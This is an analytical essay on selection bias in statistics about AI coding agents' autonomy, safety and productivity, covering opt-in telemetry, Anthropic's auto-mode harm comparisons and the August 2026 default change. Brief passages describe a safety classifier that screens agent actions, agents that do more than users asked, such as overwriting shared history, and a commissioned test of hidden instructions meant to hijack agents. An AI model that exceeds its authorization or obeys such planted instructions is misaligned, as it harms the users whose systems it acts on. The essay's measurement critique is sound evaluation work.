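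If a developer throws away everything the agent produced, Entire never publishes the log. Baumann and colleagues calculate how much these missing sessions could lower the average success score, which a model rated from 0 to 100. The recorded sessions average 73.2. If a fraction *a* of all sessions were missing and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be (1 − *a*) × 73.2.

| Share of all sessions abandoned and missing | Average success score |
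|---|---|
| None | 73.2 |
| 10% | 65.9 |
| 20% | 58.6 |
| 30% | 51.2 |

Nobody knows the real share of sessions that are abandoned. Their effect on turn length is harder to guess, since the agent may have spent an hour unwatched on the wrong approach, or the user may have stopped it after ten seconds.

Donated data can also change quickly as more people join. Between the April and September 2026 releases, SWE-chat grew from 205 projects to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The share of agent-written code that survived into commits rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Better agents and new contributors may each explain part of the rise. The September figure covers only the 47.7% of sessions that Baumann and colleagues could match clearly to committed code. Sessions are hard to separate when several contribute to one commit, so people who run agents in parallel are probably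 underrepresented.

Claude Code turns in SWE-chat had a median length of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes. In Anthropic's telemetry, the median was about 45 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was just over 45 minutes. The two datasets cover different periods, so these differences can't be attributed to who donates sessions, but neither dataset shows consistently greater autonomy.

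### The missing denominator

Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out that a study of public traces has to treat everyone without a trace as a non-user. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers, 300 of them use an agent, and 200 of those leave a public trace. A trace study would put adoption at 20% instead of 30%. The 800 engineers it counted as non-users would include 100 users, which would also distort comparisons between the two groups. If users merge six pull requests a week and non-users four, the 800 would average 4.25, and the study would measure a gap of 1.75 instead of 2.

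The personnel records in the Microsoft study provide the missing denominator, the total number of adopters and non-adopters. An employer could use the same method for autonomous modes and report how many of its engineers ever turned one on, not just what share of active users did. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such list of the world's developers. SWE-chat also lacks a denominator, because nobody has counted the sessions that developers chose not to publish.

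### Representativeness against consent

Collecting data from everyone by default would remove much of the selection at the recording stage, but many users object to that. The maintainers of Go, a programming language developed at Google, had this argument in public when Cox (2023) proposed, in *Transparent Telemetry for Open-Source Projects*, that Go's compiler and related tools send usage counts to Google unless the user opted out. Cox argued that bug reports and surveys had not been enough. For example, from 2020 a mistake forced many Mac users to install Apple's developer tools before they could compile even simple programs, and the Go team didn't notice until late 2022 because nobody reported it.

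Under the proposal, reports would contain weekly totals and no user or machine identifiers, and Google would publish them all. About 16,000 reports would give 1% accuracy at 99% confidence, so with two million installations, each would need to report less than once a year on average. That calculation assumes a random sample. Volunteers could supply enough reports by reporting more often, but those reports can't represent people who didn't opt in. Cox acknowledged that even the default-on version would miss short-lived machines and anyone who opted out in the first week.

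Some people objected only to the default. Jan Mercl, replying to Cox's announcement in *Go and telemetry* (2023), liked the approach and agreed with most of the first post but called opt-out "a non-starter". In the GitHub discussion *telemetry in the Go toolchain*, one commenter said that what people do on their own computers is not the Go team's business by default, however useful the data or careful the design. Another, who claimed no stake in the matter, argued that once software has a channel for sending data, its owners can later change what they send. This commenter thought opt-in might be worth having because it would let users consent knowingly, even if the data lost nine-tenths of its value. Several people didn't trust Google. Cox switched the plan to opt-in later that month.

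The objections are stronger for coding agents, whose transcripts can contain private code and a person's full instructions. But some autonomy statistics don't require transcripts. A counter of the kind Cox proposed is enough to measure the share of sessions in bypass mode, while estimating task difficulty requires a person or a program to read the request. A company could reasonably collect the counts from nearly everyone and read requests only from people who agree.

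Go's later experience partly supports both sides. *Telemetry in Go 1.23 and beyond* (2024) reports that recruiting volunteers through blog posts and release notes produced a skewed sample, with almost no Windows data from early adopters of telemetry in gopls, Go's code-editor support tool. The Go team added a prompt in a popular code editor to reach more people. Even with only a fraction of the reports it wanted, the team had already found bugs that it thinks it could not reasonably have found otherwise. A single report is enough to reveal a crash or show that an agent ran alone for an hour, but estimates of how many users experience crashes, or let an agent run that long, depend on who agreed to report.

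## Comparing autonomous sessions with supervised ones

Companies also use their records to argue that an autonomous mode is safer or more productive than manual approval. That claim depends on how the autonomous sessions would have gone if the same people had done the same tasks under manual approval. Nobody observes this, so companies have to use actual manual sessions for comparison, often by other people and on other tasks. Even an accurate average for each mode is therefore not enough to support the claim.

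Let Y₁ be the outcome of a session in the autonomous mode and Y₀ the outcome the same session would have had under manual approval. D is 1 if the user chose the autonomous mode. The observed gap then has two parts:

E[Y₁ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=0] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | D=1] + (E[Y₀ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=0])

The first part is the mode's average effect in the sessions where people chose it. The part in parentheses is the gap that would remain if everyone approved actions by hand, and it comes entirely from differences in users and tasks.

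Suppose, with invented numbers, that sessions on live systems cause serious harm 5% of the time and other sessions 1% of the time, whichever mode people use. If half of the manual sessions and a tenth of the autonomous ones involve live systems, 3% of manual sessions and 1.4% of autonomous ones cause serious harm. The autonomous mode looks more than twice as safe even though the mode has no effect on harm.

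### Serious harm in flagged sessions

In its August 2026 case for auto mode, Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June. Its safety pipeline had flagged all of them for review, and they came only from accounts that had agreed to data use. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on severity and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant a reversible local action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

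Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The share was higher in manual sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

One source of selection bias in this comparison is the user's choice of mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how engineers at three of Anthropic's customers choose. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Kai Zhou of the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all coding but returns to manual review when Claude comments on a colleague's pull request. Anthropic encourages this sorting by recommending that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure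 themselves.

If many developers work like Kunsman, the sessions where a severity-7 accident is possible will be concentrated in the manual group, as in the invented example. We can't tell how common this habit is from three customers chosen for a company blog, but some of auto mode's most enthusiastic users do have it.

Sorting by user could also work in the other direction. Auto mode was still new in May and June, so its users may have been bolder than average. Anthropic had launched it in March as a preview on one plan and announced general availability only in July. Many of these early users might otherwise have used bypass mode, as Kunsman says of his own choice. For them the relevant comparison is between auto mode and bypass mode, but Anthropic gives no harm rate for flagged bypass sessions.

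Flagging is the second selection step. The published percentages describe flagged sessions, so the number of harmful sessions also depends on how many sessions the pipeline flags. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, and the pipeline flags 100 manual sessions and 300 auto sessions.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions (invented) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged sessions (invented) | 100 | 300 |
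| Share of flagged sessions with serious unintended harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Flagged sessions with serious unintended harm | 6.3 | 7.2 |

Auto mode now has slightly more harmful sessions, even though Anthropic's published percentages haven't changed. The ranking reverses once the pipeline flags auto sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in either mode, or what causes a session to be flagged.

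One reason to think the flagging rates differ is that a longer session gives the pipeline more actions to flag. The classifier's own refusals might also trigger flags, and Vorwerck reports that about 10% of session transcripts in an analysis at Gusto included a refusal. If refusals do trigger flags, the classifier will have stopped the harm in many flagged auto sessions, and the 2.4% will be low partly because the mode works. But more false alarms in auto mode would also lower the percentage, without preventing any harm.

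Counting harm per session may also overstate the risk of auto mode if its sessions get more done. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. But removing prompts removes interruptions by definition, and people start jobs in auto mode that they would never start with prompts on. Zhou, for example, once left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Still, if auto sessions do even twice as much work as manual ones, auto mode's 7.2 harmful sessions would mean less harm per unit of work than manual mode's 6.3.

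The flagged sessions are weak evidence about which mode is safer. Anthropic could make them much more informative by publishing the share of sessions flagged in each mode and grading a random sample of the unflagged ones. Comparing only sessions with access to production systems would reduce the bias that comes from users choosing their own mode.

### The 25% pull-request figure

Anthropic's August post also states that among "Teams & Enterprise adopters", auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic presents this as evidence that fewer interruptions increase output, but doesn't specify whether the baseline is the same people before they switched or colleagues who never switched. It also gives no period, number of users or margin of error, and doesn't mention any adjustment for how productive these users already were.

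A gap of this size could easily appear even if auto mode had no effect on output. Suppose busy developers ship eight pull requests a week and others ship four, whichever mode they use. If half of the auto mode users are busy developers, compared with a fifth of the other users, the auto mode users average 6 pull requests a week, 25% more than the other users' average of 4.8.

Busy developers are likely to be over-represented among auto mode users because they face the most prompts. Comparing the same people before and after they switch would remove that problem, but they might switch when a large project begins, and newer models could raise their output over the same months. The 25% figure may be right, but without a stated baseline it can't be used to estimate auto mode's effect.

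### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's strongest evidence on safety comes from a controlled study in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

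Testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the danger, so the number of commands both caught and the number both missed can be found by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
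| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the classifier judged the same commands, so the choice of mode or task cannot explain the gap. The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the classifier. If either one could stop a command, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%.

A high catch rate would mean little if the classifier blocked nearly everything. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands either side refused in this study. But it found that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions.

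It is less clear how well the testers represent developers at work. They were not working on their own code, so a bad command could do them no harm, and they may have approved prompts more freely than someone whose database was at risk. But even among the careful code reviewers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 61% often approved at least one kind of action in their own work without close review. In Anthropic's usage data, people reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests. Some of that difference must arise because plans more often need changing, but it is also consistent with people reading plans and clicking through prompts.

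The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation. Selection could also contribute, because testers who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic does not say whether the vendor timed the swap at random.

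The commands were probably easier for the classifier to catch than many real dangers. In real sessions, trouble often comes from an agent doing slightly more than the user wanted. Anthropic's earlier test included 52 real actions of this kind, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. Asking an agent to clean up a pull request, for example, doesn't authorize it to overwrite the shared history. A swapped-in command that nobody requested doesn't test that judgment in the same way.

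Even the 52 cases are a selected sample, because they come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Dangers that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic calls moving to auto mode "arguably a regression" for a person who reviews every action carefully. The tester study supports auto mode as a replacement for habitual clicking, which may be how most users work but isn't how Kunsman checks changes to a live system.

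The study and the flagged sessions also imply advantages of different sizes. Testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did. If that ratio held in practice and agents proposed equally dangerous actions in both modes, manual sessions should cause about eight times as much harm as autonomous ones. Among flagged sessions, the ratio is 2.6. More careful users, subtler dangers, differences in tasks and uneven flagging could each explain the discrepancy, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither confirms the size of the advantage implied by the other.

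Assigning the tasks also allows a comparison of auto mode with bypass mode. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which hidden instructions were meant to hijack the agent. None of the attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. In bypass mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if that figure covers the same three models. The models resisted nearly all of these attacks without the classifier, so it could add little protection.

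### Output before and after adoption at Microsoft

When nobody can assign the mode, a company can at least check whether adopters differed from other users before they adopted it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues did this for their estimate that early users of command-line agents at Microsoft merged 24% more pull requests. That estimate covers any use of such an agent, whatever its permission settings, so its closeness to Anthropic's 25% does not confirm Anthropic's figure. But Anthropic could use the same method for auto mode.

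The method, called synthetic control, estimates what adopters would have produced without the tools. Murphy-Hill and colleagues randomly split engineers who never used either tool into ten groups and averaged each group's daily output. Using 461 days of data from before the rollout, they fitted a model that predicts the adopters' output from those ten averages, then used it to project that output over the next 115 days. The adopters' actual output was 24.0% above the projection, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

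If adopters had always merged twice as many pull requests as everyone else, the model's projection would include that ratio, so it would not appear as an effect. The model also mostly accounts for holidays and company-wide deadlines, since they affect both groups, but it does not account for events that affect only adopters. If a group of engineers adopted Claude Code in January because they were starting a new product, the projection would miss the pull requests they would have merged for that product without Claude Code.

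Murphy-Hill and colleagues ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis as if the rollout had happened on October 6, 2025, when there should have been no effect. The estimate was −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%. This is good evidence that adopters weren't already pulling far ahead. The test could miss a smaller drift of several percent, though, and it can't detect anything that began in January along with the tools. Murphy-Hill and colleagues accept that their main estimate may still be biased because adopters selected themselves.

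### The same person in different weeks

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Their model, in simplified notation, is:

log E[PRs(i, w)] = α(i) + τ(w) + β(d)

Here i is the engineer, w is the week and d is the number of days that week on which the engineer used one of the tools. The term α(i) accounts for everything about an engineer that stays constant, including skill and risk tolerance, and τ(w) accounts for whatever affects the whole company in a given week. β(d) is the association between use and output that remains. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks with three days of use than in their own weeks with none, and 50.1% more in weeks with five or more.

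Some of this increase may reflect attendance, because the model does not include hours worked. An engineer who opens the agent and merges one pull request every working day will have five days of use and five merges in a full week, and none of either in a week of leave, even if the agent is useless. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also note that people may have lighter tasks in weeks of heavy use, and they treat the result as an association. They warn that counting merged pull requests favors small, frequent changes and can miss declines in quality. They also disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns the maker of Copilot CLI.

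An earlier Microsoft study, *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), dealt with attendance more directly. It followed 16,223 engineers for 43 weeks of 2025, when most of them used Copilot inside a code editor. It dropped weeks with under ten hours of computer activity and compared weeks with similar amounts of time spent coding and browsing. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in weeks of heavy Copilot use than in weeks without it. This estimate could be too low because the method leaves out any benefit from Copilot saving coding time.

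Heilman and colleagues then checked whether the same pattern appeared where Copilot for coding should have had little effect. Using Copilot in programs such as Word and Teams predicted almost no change in pull requests, which is evidence against the idea that people use more AI of every kind in productive weeks. An engineer's use of Copilot for coding predicted a change of only 1% to 2% in teammates' output, so team deadlines are an unlikely explanation. The result was also consistent with checks for smaller pull requests and easier types of work. Such checks can't rule out every reason someone might use Copilot more in a week that would have been productive anyway.

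The size of an effect can also depend heavily on the statistical method. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that set its developers a public productivity target. Before adoption, output followed similar trends among developers who later took up AI and those who did not. Every method gave a positive estimate of the effect, but the largest (0.35) was almost three times the smallest (0.13). More productive developers also accumulated AI use faster, so a simple comparison of heavy and light users would exaggerate the benefit.

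Comparing each person's sessions across permission modes would remove stable differences in risk tolerance, which telemetry doesn't record, but not differences in the work done in each mode. Kunsman's manual sessions involve production infrastructure and his auto sessions mostly don't, so a comparison within his own records would still make auto mode look safer because its assignments are easier. Comparing tools has a similar difficulty. Engineers who used only Copilot CLI merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used it, while those who used only Claude Code merged 11.4% more in weeks when they used that. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that people may use the two tools for different kinds of work.

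### The same task in two products

Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, tried to hold both the person and the task constant. They compared two Perplexity products: Search, which answers questions, and Computer, an agent that carries out tasks. Among people who had used both between February and May 2026, they selected pairs of sessions, one in each product, that the same person had opened with requests differing in little more than punctuation and spacing. They analyzed 10,000 pairs from 8,357 people.

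Computer sessions lasted 26 minutes on average, and Search sessions lasted 33 seconds. The medians were 9 minutes for Computer and 14 seconds for Search. The requests were almost identical, so the gap can't be merely the result of people giving questions to Search and projects to Computer. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* is skeptical of the study because three of the study's four authors work for Perplexity, but it still calls the matching of requests sound.

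The matching has a flaw, however. To exclude sessions that resembled Search, Yang and colleagues kept a Computer session only if the agent used at least one tool for carrying out work, such as running code or creating a file. But choosing Computer partly determines whether the agent uses such a tool. Suppose a third of the otherwise eligible Computer sessions only answered a question and took one minute. Including them would cut the average from 26 minutes to about 18. The gap would still be very large, but the 26-minute average covers only requests on which the agent did substantial work.

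People who submit the same request twice may also be unusual. Some were probably trying out a new product, and others may have turned to Computer because they were disappointed with Search. The second group might be more determined to finish the job and keep their sessions going longer. Computer sessions averaged 5.3 user messages, compared with 2.8 for Search, and the gap in runtime was about half as large per message as per session.

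Yang and colleagues estimate that Computer cuts the time for a task from 269 minutes to 36, but they did not time people doing the tasks. The 36 minutes is the agent's runtime plus an assumed 10 minutes of human oversight. To get the 269, they assigned a human time to each of the agent's actions, such as 15 minutes for writing a new file, and assumed that a person would follow the same steps. An agent that writes four unnecessary files would therefore appear to save an extra hour. A language model given only the request separately estimated the human time at 227 minutes. Yang and colleagues also calculate that Computer would still be faster if their times per action were seven times too high.

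Yang and colleagues also found fewer signs of dissatisfaction with Computer, judging by whether users corrected it or asked again. PPC Land points out that, by this measure, someone who accepts a polished but wrong result counts as satisfied. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that early users were disproportionately paying customers and heavy users, and that the matching covers only tasks people would also bring to Search.

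Anthropic could match auto and manual sessions in a similar way, by developer, code repository and opening request. But the wording of a request leaves out much of what makes it dangerous. The same developer can type "run the migration" for a disposable test database or for the live one. Matching would also have to account for the systems and passwords the agent could reach. If developers never use auto mode on live systems, the manual sessions on those systems would have no match, and the comparison could not estimate how auto mode would perform there.

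## Estimating typical use from opt-in data

Figures from autonomous modes mostly describe people who chose those modes, but readers usually want to know about typical use. That can mean use in a typical session, by a typical user of the product or by a typical worker, and the estimates can differ widely.

### Typical sessions, users and workers

If everyone in the earlier 1,000-user example switches the mode on, the median user is a novice whose turns last 5 minutes, because novices outnumber experts four to one. But experts run 2,000 of the 3,600 sessions each week, so the median session lasts 20 minutes. Which median to use depends on whether the question is what most of the agent's work looks like (20 minutes) or what most customers do with it (5 minutes).

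Published samples usually consist of sessions. Anthropic's June study covers only about 1.7 sessions per person over seven months. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to the study, so the sample can contain only a small part of what these people did. If Anthropic drew the sessions at random, an analyst describing the typical user would have to divide each session's weight by the total number of sessions its user had in those seven months.

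The typical worker differs even more from the people in the opt-in data. Twenty hours is half of a normal working week, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering was far ahead of every other field in the February data. In early 2026, the typical worker probably didn't use an agent, and so gave agents no autonomy. Claude Code records contain few of the tasks needed to estimate how much autonomy such a worker would give an agent after starting to use one.

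Extreme values aren't typical in any of these senses. In the February study, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. Someone with 30 turns a day and average habits would have a turn that long about once every 33 working days.

### Reweighting

If an opt-in sample contains too many experts, an analyst can give each expert less weight. The analyst sorts people into groups by traits that the records contain, averages each group separately, and combines the averages according to each group's share of the target population:

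estimate = Σ (group's share of the target population) × (average among group members who opted in)

In the 1,000-user example, the opted-in experts average 20 minutes and the opted-in novices 5. Experts are 20% of all users, so the weighted estimate is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 minutes. This is the correct average if all users had the mode on, whereas the unweighted average was 14. Each of the 120 experts who opted in counts as a third of a person, and each of the 80 novices as two people. These uneven weights make the estimate less precise. By a standard approximation, the weighted average from these 200 people is about as precise as an unweighted average from 120.

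In Anthropic's February study, newer users auto-approved about 20% of their sessions and the most experienced about 40%. Suppose nine in ten users were newer and one in ten were highly experienced. The average user would then auto-approve 22% of their sessions. If each experienced user also ran ten times as many sessions as a newer one, about 31% of all sessions would be auto-approved.

Reweighting assumes that within each group, people who opt in would behave like people who stay out. The 1,000-user example meets this assumption only because it gives all novices the same turn length. If the 720 novices who stayed out would have shorter turns than the 80 who opted in, the estimate is too high by 0.72 minutes for every minute of difference. For the 80 experts who stayed out, the same difference would add an error of only 0.08 minutes. A company checking its estimate should therefore start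 with the novices who stayed out, perhaps by paying a random sample of them to try the mode.

Unrecorded traits such as risk tolerance can break the assumption. In the earlier example with four equal groups, skill and risk tolerance each added 10 minutes to a turn, and everyone opted in except people with neither trait. If everyone had the mode on, the average would be 15 minutes, but the people who opted in average 18.3. An analyst who knows only that half of all users are skilled would average the skilled adopters' 20 minutes with the unskilled adopters' 15 and get 17.5, which removes only a quarter of the bias.

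Measuring risk tolerance as well wouldn't be enough in this case, because nobody who is both unskilled and cautious opted in, and the analyst therefore has no average for that group. In practice, a few such people usually opt in, but their reasons may be unusual.

Users' choice of tasks causes a similar problem. In the 1,000-user example, weighting experts and novices correctly still gives an average of 8 minutes, while the average over all tasks is 6, because the autonomous records contain none of the tasks that people keep under manual approval. If users instead ran one in fifty database jobs autonomously, the analyst could count each of those jobs fifty times. But they would probably be the safest database jobs, and a few unusual sessions could determine the result.

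### Bounds without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski developed a more cautious method, which calculates every answer that is possible if the missing cases could have had any outcome. Suppose a company wants to know in what share of its sessions the agent could work for ten minutes without needing a correction if nobody had to approve its actions. A quarter of sessions are autonomous, and the agent manages this in 60% of them. Nobody knows how the other three-quarters would have gone without approvals.

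Suppose a quarter of sessions are autonomous and 60% of those succeed. The quarter matches Anthropic's figure for interactive sessions that start in bypass mode, but the 60% is invented. Successful autonomous sessions then make up 0.25 × 0.6 = 15% of all sessions. The share of all sessions in which the agent would succeed autonomously must lie between 15% and 90%. It is 15% if the agent would have failed in every manual session, and 15% + 75% = 90% if it would have succeeded in all of them.

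If a share p of sessions is autonomous and a share q of those has a given property, the share of all sessions with that property lies between pq and pq + (1 − p). The gap between these bounds is 1 − p, the share of sessions not observed in autonomous mode, so collecting more telemetry would not narrow it.

The width of the range, from 15% to 90%, shows how much a more precise claim depends on assumptions. An analyst who reports 60% for all sessions has assumed that manual sessions would have succeeded at the same rate as autonomous ones. A weaker assumption is that they would have succeeded at no higher a rate, because people tend to use autonomous modes where the agent needs less help. That lowers the upper bound from 90% to 60%. If the company also tests a random sample of its manual tasks and concludes that the agent would succeed in at least 20% of them, the lower bound rises to 15% +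 0.75 × 20% = 30%. Adding assumptions one at a time lets people dispute each separately.

The method also works for sessions that a company leaves out of its data. Suppose the company excludes scripted sessions, which are 30% of all sessions, and 40% of the remaining interactive sessions have no manual approval. The share of all sessions without manual approval is then between 28% and 58%. The true figure is probably close to 58%, because a scripted session normally has nobody present to approve anything.

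Turn length is harder to bound. A share can't exceed 100%, but a turn has no natural maximum, so a few extremely long turns among the missing sessions could raise the average to almost any level. The median is less sensitive to extreme turns, but if people used the mode in only 25% of sessions, it would have no useful bounds either, because the missing sessions would be the majority and could all be longer or all shorter. With 80% of sessions in the mode, the median over all sessions would have to lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the sessions observed. Raising the share of sessions in the mode, for example by changing a default setting, is therefore more informative than collecting more data from the same volunteers.

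### The August 2026 default change as a natural experiment

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall 2026, *PSA*). Enterprise plans, API accounts and cloud providers such as Amazon Bedrock stayed opt-in for several more weeks. Users didn't choose the date, so comparing their behavior before and after it avoids much of the selection bias that comes from comparing people who chose different modes.

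The change divides users into three groups. Some would use auto mode whatever the default. Default followers use it only because sessions now start in it. The rest pin another mode in their settings or switch back by hand. According to Anthropic, people who had already set a different default kept it, although Claude Code might ask them once whether to change. A Team administrator could also set a default for the whole organization, so some people kept another mode because their employer chose it.

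Only default followers change modes on August 14, so any change in the overall average should come from them. An estimator named after the statistician Abraham Wald uses this to calculate the effect of the mode on that group:

effect = (average after − average before) / (share using the mode after − share using it before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of users in auto mode rises from 30% to 80% and the average number of actions per prompt rises from 10 to 12. Half of all users switch, and their change alone raises the overall average by 2, so their own average must rise by 2 / 0.5 = 4 actions. The table shows one set of group averages that fits these numbers.

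| Group | Share of users | Actions per prompt before | Actions per prompt after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would use auto mode anyway | 30% | 17 | 17 |
| Default followers | 50% | 7 | 11 |
| Keep another mode | 20% | 7 | 7 |
| Everyone | 100% | 10 | 12 |

Before the switch, auto mode users averaged 17 actions and everyone else averaged 7. An analyst who attributed the whole gap to the mode would estimate its effect at 10 actions, two and a half times its effect on default followers.

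With auto mode on, people who opt in average 17 actions and people who follow the default average 11. People who keep another mode now average 7. Their average with auto mode on is not observed, but suppose it would be between 7 and 11. If everyone used auto mode, the overall average would then be between 12 and 12.8 actions, far below the opt-in average of 17.

The Wald estimate combines the effects of everything that changes when a session runs in auto mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. The 4 extra actions might come partly from that nudge, so they can't be attributed to removing permission prompts alone.

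### Why the experiment is imperfect

The formula works only if the new default affected the average solely by moving people into auto mode. However, Anthropic stopped charging users on these plans for the classifier's extra tokens on August 7, a week before the default changed. Cheaper sessions might lead people who already used auto mode to give the agent more work. If their average rose by one action as a result, the average over everyone would rise by 2.3 instead of 2, and the Wald estimate would be 4.6. The overhead was small, so the effect on existing users may have been small too. But free classification could also have persuaded some people to switch who wouldn't have switched because of the default alone.

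The week between August 7 and August 14 offers a partial check, because the classifier was already free while auto mode was still opt-in. However, Anthropic announced the free classifier in the same post that presented auto mode as safer than manual review, so a rise in use that week could reflect the price, the safety claims or the publicity.

Models and habits also change over time, so an analyst could use accounts that stayed opt-in to estimate what would have happened without the new default. Suppose auto mode use among Enterprise users rose from 20% to 25% over the same weeks and their actions per prompt rose from 14 to 14.5. Subtracting those changes gives (2 − 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.05), or about 3.3 actions. This assumes that, without the new default, use and actions would have risen by the same amounts in both groups.

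Enterprise accounts became a worse comparison group in late August, when a release changed the default model for seat-based Enterprise subscriptions to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Changelog*. If the new model added another half an action per prompt for those accounts, the adjusted estimate would fall from 3.3 to 2.2, even though auto mode's effect on Pro, Max and Team users had not changed. The cleanest comparison therefore covers roughly the two weeks after August 14, which may be too short for people to form new habits.

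Not everyone on the affected plans got the new default. The September version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists minimum software versions for macOS, Linux and Windows, and people who hadn't updated still started in manual mode. So did people who had turned off the downloads that Claude Code uses to enable new features. The late-August release also fixed a bug that had started some new installations in manual mode. These exceptions cause little error if the analyst uses the mode each session ran in. But an analyst who assumed that everyone on a Pro plan had switched would put the rise in use at 70 points instead of 50, and so estimate an effect of 2.9 instead of 4.

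Some recorded choices may have been accidental. According to Anthropic, the one-time offer to make auto mode the default could appear in unattended sessions, where a stray keypress might accept it unread. The same release also fixed this. The formula assumes that nobody left auto mode because of the notice about the new default, but a few people who would otherwise have kept using it might have done so.

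Bypass mode complicates the estimate further. Someone who accepts the offer after using bypass mode goes from almost no checks to a classifier, and may get fewer actions per prompt. The Wald estimate would average this effect with the effect on people who came from manual approval. A company could separate the two by grouping users by the mode they used in July and calculating the estimate for each group. Following the same people through August would also keep new customers from changing the averages.

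Anthropic could have avoided most of these problems by randomly choosing which accounts got the new default first. Delaying it by even a month for a random tenth of accounts would have provided a comparison group with the same prices, models and publicity. Analysts would still have needed the Wald formula, because some people in both groups would have overridden the default.

Employers can create similar evidence by making an opt-in mode the default. Anthropic reports that the company Garner Health did this with auto mode for all 550 of its employees. Usage figures from before and after the change would include people who would never have looked for the setting. However, the figures would cover only one company, which was already enthusiastic about agents.

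### Figures before and after the switch

The July average for auto mode covers users who sought out the mode, while the September average also includes users who kept the default settings. In the invented example, the published average would fall from 17 actions per prompt in July to 13.25 in September, because default followers make up five-eighths of auto mode users by then. That is a drop of more than a fifth, even though no user's agent did less.

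In July, a developer in manual mode might never have thought about permissions. By late November, according to Anthropic, terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen manual mode or disabled auto mode, the session's model didn't support auto mode, or the organization used a configuration for US health-privacy rules. Manual sessions had therefore become a selected sample too, and a comparison between modes in November could be more or less biased than one in July.

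Even before August, the group of people who could opt in kept changing. Anthropic extended auto mode to the Pro plan in the week of May 18, and in early June it became available on the cloud services Bedrock, Vertex and Foundry to customers who set a special variable. An opt-in rate for all Claude Code users in April would have included many people without access to the mode.

The later rollout came in stages, and Anthropic's release notes show other changes close to most of them.

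| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Classifier charges end on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans |
| August 14 | New Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode |
| September 19 | A classifier without extra charges becomes the default for Enterprise, API and cloud-provider users |
| September 22 | Anthropic releases Opus 5.5, and the default model on Pro and Team Standard plans changes from Sonnet to Opus |
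| September 25 | Interactive sessions on cloud providers or with telemetry off start in auto mode |
| September 28 | Interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan and provider; Anthropic releases Sonnet 5.5 |
| September 29 | Scripted runs on cloud providers or with telemetry off also start in auto mode |
| October 16 | Those scripted runs go back to manual mode |

Enterprise users got the new default within days of new models and free classification, so a jump in their agents' run length at the end of September could come from any of these changes. In a staggered rollout, groups that have not switched yet can serve as a comparison for those that have, but Pro users make a poor comparison group for September because many of them moved from Sonnet to the larger Opus model on September 22.

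Auto mode also changed, although its label in the records stayed the same. On September 23, the classifier began checking read-only and sandboxed shell commands too where it ran on Anthropic's servers. These commands had previously run without waiting for it. A company could therefore report fewer completed actions in auto mode after that date because the mode's checks had become stricter.

The set of people in the records changed again in October. Anthropic says that since October 26, Claude Code's extension for the VS Code editor has turned off its own telemetry for users who disabled telemetry in VS Code. If those users are more cautious than others, losing their records would slightly raise the measured average autonomy. On October 22, Anthropic also said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, so a November figure for "auto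 mode users" could include people who do office work and don't program.

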